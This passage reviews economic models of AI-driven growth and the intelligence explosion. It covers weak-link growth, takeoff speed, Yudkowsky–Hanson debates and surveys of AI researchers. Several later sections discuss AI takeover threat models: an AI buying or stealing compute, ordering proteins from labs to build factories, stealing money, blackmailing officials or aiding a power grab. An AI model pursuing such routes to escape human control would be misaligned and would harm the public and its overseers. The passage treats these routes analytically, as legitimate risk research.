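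In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones considers both rapid acceleration and business as usual plausible, and thinks the outcome will probably fall between them. Electricity, the car and the internet didn't raise long-run American growth, but they may have kept it from slowing as older ideas ran out, and AI might do no more than that. But if AI eventually automates almost every weak link, Jones thinks growth could exceed 5 percent a year. Jones also warns that the dangers may arrive before the benefits, because an attacker who uses AI to hack a bank or a virology laboratory needs to break only one link, while improving output requires progress on nearly all of them.

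### Does the model build in slow change?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), the data scientist and blogger Dominic Coey says the model describes the past reasonably well but will not persuade anyone who expects AI to be different. Coey points out that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern. But in reality, companies would have strong reasons to direct research at whatever was holding them back.

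This objection is only partly convincing. Scarce tasks do earn high returns in a weak-link economy, as Jones emphasises. But companies have always had a reason to automate expensive labour, so the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year already reflects those efforts. Coey's argument holds only if AI makes directed research more effective than it used to be, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the incentive alone.

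Coey also objects that the model can't represent AI improving itself, because it doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas. This omission matters more, because Davidson, Halperin and colleagues get explosive growth from feedback loops between software, chips and other fields, and a model with a single research sector can't include those loops.

AI might also make research itself more productive, though Coey says the evidence is still anecdotal. Coey also suggests that the model include digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment in AI. But the model's machines can already replace people completely at a task, so digital workers would speed up growth only if they became good at the remaining human tasks sooner than those machines do.

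### Exploding capabilities, 5 percent growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous.

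They recommend thinking about how rich a country will be before thinking about growth rates. Growth of 4.7 percent a year doubles income in 15 years, which would already be an extraordinary change. Growth of 16.6 percent makes a country 10 times as rich in 15 years and 100 times as rich in 30. If growth instead begins at 2 percent and rises steadily, it has to exceed 7 percent by year 15 for income to double by then.

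Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires all of the following:

- AI automates work quickly throughout the economy
- people keep spending heavily on the things it automates
- someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it
- cyber incidents caused by AI don't destroy much of the economy's value
- automated research makes technology improve explosively.

The condition about spending is the least obvious. Suppose half of all spending goes on things AI can make, and their output grows by 30 percent a year while output of everything else grows by 1 percent. The economy then grows by 15.5 percent. If the things AI can make become so cheap that they take only a tenth of spending, the economy grows by 3.9 percent, even though AI is improving as fast as before. People would be spending most of their money on things AI still couldn't provide, such as land or another person's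 attention.

The condition about research is less clearly necessary. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that reinvesting output in more AI workers could produce 30 percent growth without new technology. Moll and Imas themselves show that a standard textbook model can produce a short explosion once machines replace labour. Their argument is therefore strongest on how quickly automation would spread and what people would buy. They have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. Winning would not confirm their baseline, because they would also win if growth reached 12 percent.

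### Three scenarios to 2030

Even with weak links, growth can be very fast for a few years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Anthropic Institute, models the American economy to 2030 with σ at 0.5. Its scenarios differ in how much cognitive work AI can affect, how widely people use it, how much it improves each task and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. Charles Jones went on leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic in June 2026.

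| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Growth rises by less than half a point, unemployment by a tenth of a point |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Employment in cognitive jobs falls by 4% |
| Extreme | 32% higher | Growth reaches 15% a year; nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Wages in cognitive jobs end up 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI. Wages in other jobs end up 34 percent higher, because work that AI can't do becomes scarcer relative to everything else.

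Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers lead to a result close to the substantial scenario. The survey shows what the public expects, but it is weak evidence about what AI will do.

The 15 percent growth in the extreme scenario conflicts less with Moll and Imas than it seems to. The same 32 percent gain would add only 1.9 points a year to growth if it were spread over 15 years. The model stops in 2030, so it can't show whether the fast growth continues or ends once AI has taken over the work it can do.

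Faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent in all three scenarios, because physical tasks still slow research down and new ideas take time to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound. Their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation and doesn't allow for rapid progress in robotics.

Current data can't distinguish between the scenarios, which differ little before 2027. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on total productivity still appears small. They think the recent rise in American productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

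### How quickly human tasks disappear

Much of the disagreement is about x, the rate at which machines take over the remaining human tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation adds x / (1 − σ) percentage points a year to the growth of income per person, as long as machines' share of income is stable. The table shows the result as continuous growth rates.

| Human tasks automated each year | Time for human tasks to halve | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
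|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business since 1950) | 41 years | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 4.2% (computer industry since 1987) | 17 years | 5.3 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| 10% | 7 years | 13 | 14 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 25 | 29 | 40 |

The pace of automation matters more than the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.3, Moll and Imas's growth of 4 to 5 percent requires machines to take over about 3 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, nearly twice the historical rate. Growth of 30 percent requires them to take over about 18 percent each year. A weak link limits output only while it remains, so growth can keep accelerating if machines remove the remaining links ever faster. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also find this.

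The blog Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent growth by 2040, arguing that earlier machines each did one job, whereas AI systems learn skills that carry over to many. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably still do some work for several decades, such as rewiring an old building or caring for a dementia patient through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. After that, the weak links would mostly be things like energy.

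The argument is much better supported for cognitive work than for physical work. It relies on METR's time horizons, which come largely from software tasks, and assumes that robots will follow a similar path. Jones points to self-driving cars, which were still spreading gradually more than 20 years after they succeeded in a 2005 competition run by DARPA, an American defence research agency. AI could shorten such delays by designing better robots, but companies would still have to build them in very large numbers, so the rate in the table would depend on factory output even if robots matched human workers in 2030.

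## How economists and superintelligence researchers differ

The weak-link models estimate how much an economy can produce. The writers who first warned about superintelligence worried more about how capable one AI system could become, and what it could do to people who got in its way. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks their view into three claims:

1. AI will soon do most AI research, which will dramatically speed up AI progress.
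2. This will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person at nearly all mental work.
3. Those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive.

Economists have modelled the first and third claims in detail. They have done much less work on the second, because most of their equations add AI workers without making them more intelligent.

### A chain reaction in intelligence

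Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. His paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) restated Good's argument in economic terms. In this version, the argument depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligent an AI becomes when it uses its intelligence to build larger, faster or better-designed minds.

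Yudkowsky explains the idea with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. A neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, and k is the average number that each neutron leads to in the next generation. As the team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps, activity rose and levelled off after each step until k passed 1, and then it kept rising.

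In the economists' terms, if a neutron stands for a 1 percent improvement in AI, k is the strength of the research feedback loop. The estimates of Cunningham and colleagues imply a k of about 0.6, too low to sustain an acceleration. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, proposed that a given increase in an AI's intelligence allows an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it designs, which would make k exactly 1.

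The reactor also illustrates Ord's point about generation time. At its k of 1.0006, the neutrons took about 1,155 generations to double. They doubled every two minutes, so the average generation lasted a tenth of a second. The average was that long only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged late, from decaying fragments of split atoms. If the neutrons released immediately, called prompt neutrons, had reached the same k alone, the total would have doubled every tenth of a second.

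Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI.

| Scenario | Argument for it | Expected result | Nearest case in the economists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzle: k below 1 | Small gains in performance take exponentially more computation | Even very clever AI is not worth its cost | Returns to research below one |
| Combustion: k just above 1 | The world economy has grown roughly exponentially, and no single AI matters much to it | Growth speeds up gradually | Hanson's economy of machine workers |
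| Explosion: prompt k far above 1 | Evolution did not need ever more effort to improve the human brain | One AI improves itself very quickly | Returns well above one and a short generation time |

Translating Yudkowsky's argument into economic terms leaves out the AI's own choices. Yudkowsky expects a rational agent to look for a way round anything that slows it down. Economists treat the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments as a fact about research, while Yudkowsky sees a shortage of experiments as a problem that a clever enough researcher might solve. Amodei has a similar view of bottlenecks but expects the solutions to take longer.

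### What human evolution shows

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is that going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Smarter brains did not improve the process of natural selection, so this is evidence about how hard it is to improve intelligence, separate from any feedback loop. If equal periods of selection kept producing equal percentage gains in intelligence, β in Jones's equation would be about zero, and any positive λ would be enough for an explosion once AI did the research.

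Three species are thin evidence for this conclusion. Nobody has a scale for measuring the two gains, and Yudkowsky concedes that *Homo erectus* might seem a conveniently chosen point at which to divide the history. Improvements that were easy for evolution may also be hard for engineers, or the reverse.

In a post announcing the paper, Yudkowsky interprets the growth of the brain as evidence that the benefit of extra brain tissue was increasing, whereas people often take it as evidence that bigger brains are cleverer. On this view, the benefit presumably increased because better wiring made each addition more useful, so improvements in hardware and software reinforce each other. But the benefit could also have increased because our ancestors had to compete with ever cleverer neighbours, in which case we could learn little from it about how hard it is to design a better mind.

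### Bostrom's ratio

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a simpler formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving an AI system, whether from people or from the AI itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. "Crossover" is Bostrom's term for the point at which most of the effort comes from the AI. He expects progress to speed up after that point unless recalcitrance rises steeply.

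In Jones's equation, optimization power is δ × L^λ and recalcitrance is A^(β−1). As technology improves, recalcitrance therefore stays constant if β is 1, rises if β is higher, and falls if β is lower. This means an economist and Bostrom can describe the same case in opposite ways and both be correct. If β is 0.5 and technology improves fourfold, a fixed staff achieves half the percentage growth it did before, so an economist would conclude that ideas have become harder to find. But the staff's absolute progress per year doubles, so Bostrom would conclude that recalcitrance has fallen.

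Jones's equation can't represent a sudden fall in recalcitrance, because β is constant. Bostrom suggests that a project might lack a single key insight for a long time and then jump from below human level to far above it. Byrnes similarly expects a new learning algorithm.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that Bostrom and others have not justified their confidence. A long period of accelerating growth in intelligence would be extraordinary, so Thorstad wants unusually good evidence for it. Thorstad's reasons for doubt are that ideas are getting harder to find and that bottlenecks and physical limits could slow growth. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, performance has improved roughly linearly while computing power has grown exponentially.

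The last argument depends on the scale. Every extra 400 points in a chess rating multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Better programs can also make up for less hardware. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, rated about 2,700, with Rybka 3, which reached 3,202 on a processor with about a fifth of the computing speed. Thorstad is right that ideas getting harder to find makes an explosion less likely, but this rules it out only if β is larger than λ. The demand for better evidence is harder to answer, because some measured returns to research are above one and others are below it.

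### One system or many

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated these questions on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person in 2011. Yudkowsky thought one project's AI might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected many systems to advance together, because developers copy each other, buy each other's tools and build on each other's discoveries. An AI that improved itself in isolation would have to improve faster than all the developers who traded with each other.

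They also disagreed about what would make AI powerful. Hanson's main scenario was an economy of emulations, software copies of human brains, which people could produce as fast as they could buy computers. Yudkowsky objected that this left out faster, larger and better-designed minds, all of which he thought should matter more than additional copies. He argued, for instance, that ten people working for ten years can usually achieve more than a hundred people working for one. Hanson replied to a draft of Yudkowsky's paper that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean considering it negligible. Yudkowsky accepted this, but thought the omission made Hanson's forecasts predictably too slow.

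The economists' equations help predict who pulls ahead by showing how much advantage a head start gives. In the earlier example, AI does all the research, λ is 1, β is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If a rival follows the same path six months behind, the leader's software is less than 1.5 times as efficient as the rival's throughout the first year. By the leader's tenth doubling, its software has improved 1,024-fold and the rival's 32-fold. If growth stayed exponential, the ratio between them would stay constant. A small lead could therefore become decisive, but only if progress accelerates and the rival can't catch up by copying.

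Hanson's argument about copying still applies during an acceleration. If rivals learn of each discovery within days, a laboratory may never gain much of an advantage. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless write that a self-sustaining acceleration would probably create large imbalances of power between companies and between countries, even if the initial difference in technical skill is small.

### Takeoff in months

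Forecasters concerned about superintelligence tend to expect a faster transition than economists do. *The AI explosion might never happen* quotes Davidson's impression that Yudkowsky expects the transition to take days or months. Davidson's own compute-based model puts most of the probability on a transition that takes several years.

The forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, falls between the two. They split the path to superintelligence into stages, estimated how long each would take human researchers, and divided that time by how much AI would speed up research. They guessed that the speed-up would be 5-fold with AI that can do all the coding, 25-fold with AI that matches the best researchers, 250-fold with AI that far exceeds them at research, and about 2,000-fold with superintelligence. At 250-fold, ten years of ordinary progress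 take about two weeks. In the scenario, AI goes from superhuman coding to superintelligence in less than a year.

Unlike the simplest economic models, this method allows for better researchers as well as more of them. However, its later speed-ups are for AI that nobody has observed. They also imply that a shortage of chips would do little to slow research. By the formula that Forethought uses for compute bottlenecks, a 250-fold speed-up on a fixed stock of chips requires an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of at least 0.89. *AI 2027* is therefore hard to reconcile with lower estimates, such as the 0.7 taken from American manufacturing, unless superhuman researchers could learn far more from each experiment.

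### Whether history applies to new kinds of minds

Hanson uses what psychologists call the outside view. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by imagining the details of this year's shopping. Hanson therefore compares advanced AI with the arrival of farming and industry, and distrusts new concepts that nobody has tested on familiar cases.

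Yudkowsky replies with an argument from economics. Economists had observed a fairly stable relationship between inflation and unemployment, but when governments tried to exploit it in the 1970s, employers and workers changed their expectations and it broke down. Robert Lucas concluded that forecasters must model the causes behind a pattern to predict what happens when those causes change. Yudkowsky considers Moore's law such a pattern, because it describes how fast human engineers improve chips. Engineers who think a million times as fast would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and would presumably take less than the usual two years to double the number of transistors on a chip.

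Jones's equation partly addresses Lucas's criticism. It makes progress depend on research effort instead of time, so it predicts faster progress when AI supplies more researchers. But modellers still take its parameters from human research, and those parameters could change once the researchers are machines.

Another weakness of the outside view here is that everyone picks a different comparison. Hanson chooses farming and industry, Ray Kurzweil chooses Moore's law, and one critic quoted by Yudkowsky chooses beliefs in a coming new world, which have so far always been wrong. Yudkowsky concedes, however, that a causal model full of quantities nobody can observe leaves much room for error. An advantage of the economists' approach is that researchers can measure at least some of its parameters and find it mistaken.

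### Naam, Smith and their critics

The technology writer Ramez Naam uses the economists' approach to argue against an imminent explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, which corresponds to a k of 0.1 to 0.2. The figure of 0.6 implies that the loop needs to be less than twice as strong.

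The two estimates probably differ because they make different assumptions about how much AI helps research. The higher one uses the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Their alternative method, based on spending, gives exactly Naam's range if running AI agents is a tenth of research spending. But this share can change quickly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

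Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's other arguments: OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, each improvement in AI produces less acceleration than the one before, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and chips. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. Smith adds that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas do find an acceleration, but at a rising cost for each unit of progress.

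METR's report on Anthropic, published about six weeks after Naam's article, is the most direct reply to the last point. METR found that progress had roughly doubled in speed and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Without AI, progress would have been only 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI sped it up by a factor of about 1.7. A loop as weak as Naam's would raise long-run growth by only 11 to 25 percent. The two findings can both be right, because a one-off jump in researchers' productivity speeds up progress for a while even if the loop is weak. Smith notes that METR relied on Anthropic's internal measure of capability. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public.

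Other sceptics accept that AI will do much of the work but expect some of the gains to be lost. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that adding agents and computing power to a problem leads to more and more duplicated work, which corresponds to a low λ in Jones's equation. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warns against inferring too much from Anthropic's chart of how much research Claude leads, on which the highest level of autonomy was still at zero. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify, leaving them the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks.

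The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, argues the opposite, citing AI's sudden success in mathematics. He reasons that AI research, like mathematics, has results that a computer can check, so AI can practise it thousands of times, and that much of the research consists of persistence and combining ideas from neighbouring fields. His argument is persuasive for work such as making training code faster, but less so for choosing what to study, where AI did much worse than people in the tests described earlier.

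Smith takes neither side. In a preface to Naam's article, he predicted that the AI of 2040 would look "godlike" with or without an explosion, and he doubts that debates about AI safety should centre on one. Smith is right that AI could become dangerous at a steady pace, but speed affects how well people can respond. If progress were ten times as fast as today, AI would advance as much during a six-month safety test as it now does in five years.

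### Output and power

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make an argument that hardly depends on a growth model. They treat intelligence as the ability to predict the world and steer it towards a chosen outcome. They think an AI that was much better than humanity at both, and wanted a different outcome, would defeat humanity, though nobody can predict how. Similarly, a beginner playing the best chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves.

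The closest economic concept to superintelligence is the returns to intelligence, but a production function doesn't include opponents. If one company's workers become 10 percent better, its output rises by at most about 10 percent, and no other company's output has to fall. In a contest, only the difference between the players matters. In chess, a 400-point rating lead gives a player an expected score of 91 percent, and an 800-point lead gives 99 percent. Modeling superintelligence as extra output therefore leaves out a contest between it and humans, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares fear most.

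The chess comparison is also flawed, because both players start with the same pieces, whereas a new AI would start with far fewer resources than humanity. A strong chess player who starts with too few pieces can lose to a weaker one, and nobody knows how large a handicap superior intelligence could overcome in the real world.

In less extreme cases too, power can be out of proportion to economic output. The United States spent only about 1 percent of one year's output on developing the first nuclear weapons. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a century of technological progress in a few years, and most of the dangers it lists, such as new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracy, could arise before any economic boom. In the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues consider more likely in the near term, growth statistics would give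 little warning of AI that could break into almost any computer.

Charles Jones's warning that an attacker needs to break only one weak link raises the same concern. If a company needs 20 steps to work, and each has a 95 percent chance of success, it succeeds 36 percent of the time. An attacker who tries 20 defences, each with a 5 percent chance of failing, gets through at least one 64 percent of the time. The warning applies best to cyberattacks. A biological attack has weak links of its own, because the attacker must obtain materials, make the weapon and release it, and a failure at any stage can stop the attack.

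### Whether a dangerous AI would need the wider economy

In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, an AI improves itself with computers it can buy or steal, then works out how proteins fold. It emails designs to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the molecules they make to build tiny factories. The AI needs an economy that already sells such services, but it doesn't need that economy to grow.

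AlphaFold has since largely solved the problem of predicting protein shapes, but no molecular factories have followed. This is some evidence for the economists' view that other steps would become bottlenecks. It doesn't refute the scenario, because predicting a protein's shape is much easier than designing a working factory out of proteins, and AlphaFold is not a general intelligence.

An AI trying to survive without people would need machines that could run power stations, make chips and repair each other, so economists' estimates of how fast robots and factories can multiply would apply directly. An AI trying to steal money, blackmail officials or help a small group seize power might need only the internet and some willing or deceived people. Economists' models are therefore a better guide to when AI could survive without people than to when it could first do serious harm.

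Developing an AI also depends on the outside world, because its makers need data centres and permission to build them. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such obstacles could stop an acceleration that is technically possible, though they matter less to a software explosion on chips that a company already owns.

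### What AI researchers think

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reasons were that it would amplify every other risk and that institutions would not adapt in time.

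Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas, although one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. Company researchers said they were confident because they had watched earlier objections fail. Academics said that people in their field expect scepticism, and that talk of an intelligence explosion can damage a reputation. Both groups have reasons to be biased. Believers are more likely to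 join the companies, which need to impress investors, while academics remember decades of broken promises about AI.

The interviews are better evidence of why people disagree than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many chosen for their work on related subjects and others found through recommendations. People who worry about automated research were probably more willing to be interviewed about it for an hour, so 20 out of 25 likely overstates concern among AI researchers as a whole. The interviews also took place before AI's most impressive results in mathematics, which may have changed some minds.

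The researchers' answers about whether companies would release AI that can do AI research bear directly on the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Of the 20 researchers with a clear view, half expected companies to keep such AI for themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. Twelve of the 25 mentioned the advantage over competitors as a reason to keep it. Ten mentioned the shortage of chips, since a company that sells access to its best model has less computing power for its own research. Secrecy would slow the copying that Hanson's argument relies on, and an acceleration would take longer to show up in economic data. However, some researchers doubted that companies could keep secrets for long or do without the revenue from selling their best models.

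### Where the two camps meet

When Yudkowsky announced the 2013 paper, he hoped it would inspire economists to study the intelligence explosion itself instead of technological acceleration in general. Some now do, including Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, two of whom work at METR. According to METR (2026), the two took up the subject because judging the risks of advanced AI requires forecasting how capable it will become. The group's paper cites Yudkowsky and Bostrom alongside Aghion and Charles Jones, and it lists AI misalignment among the risks of rapid progress because developers would have less time to put safeguards in place.

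The overlap extends to people who disagree about the outcome. Naam uses that paper's model to present the argument against an explosion. Narayanan doubts that an explosion is near, but thinks people should remain a bottleneck in AI research because that keeps them in control. He also proposes regulating fully autonomous self-improvement. Almost all the researchers interviewed wanted companies to be more open about their progress, but they disagreed on whether governments should set firm limits.

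The central disagreement over the second claim remains. Cunningham and colleagues decline to specify how people, AI and experiments combine to produce better algorithms, because that depends on the returns to intelligence and on how AI differs from people, both of which they consider poorly understood. They propose measuring the overall effect of better AI on research instead. This could show whether the loop is getting stronger, but only for AI that already exists.
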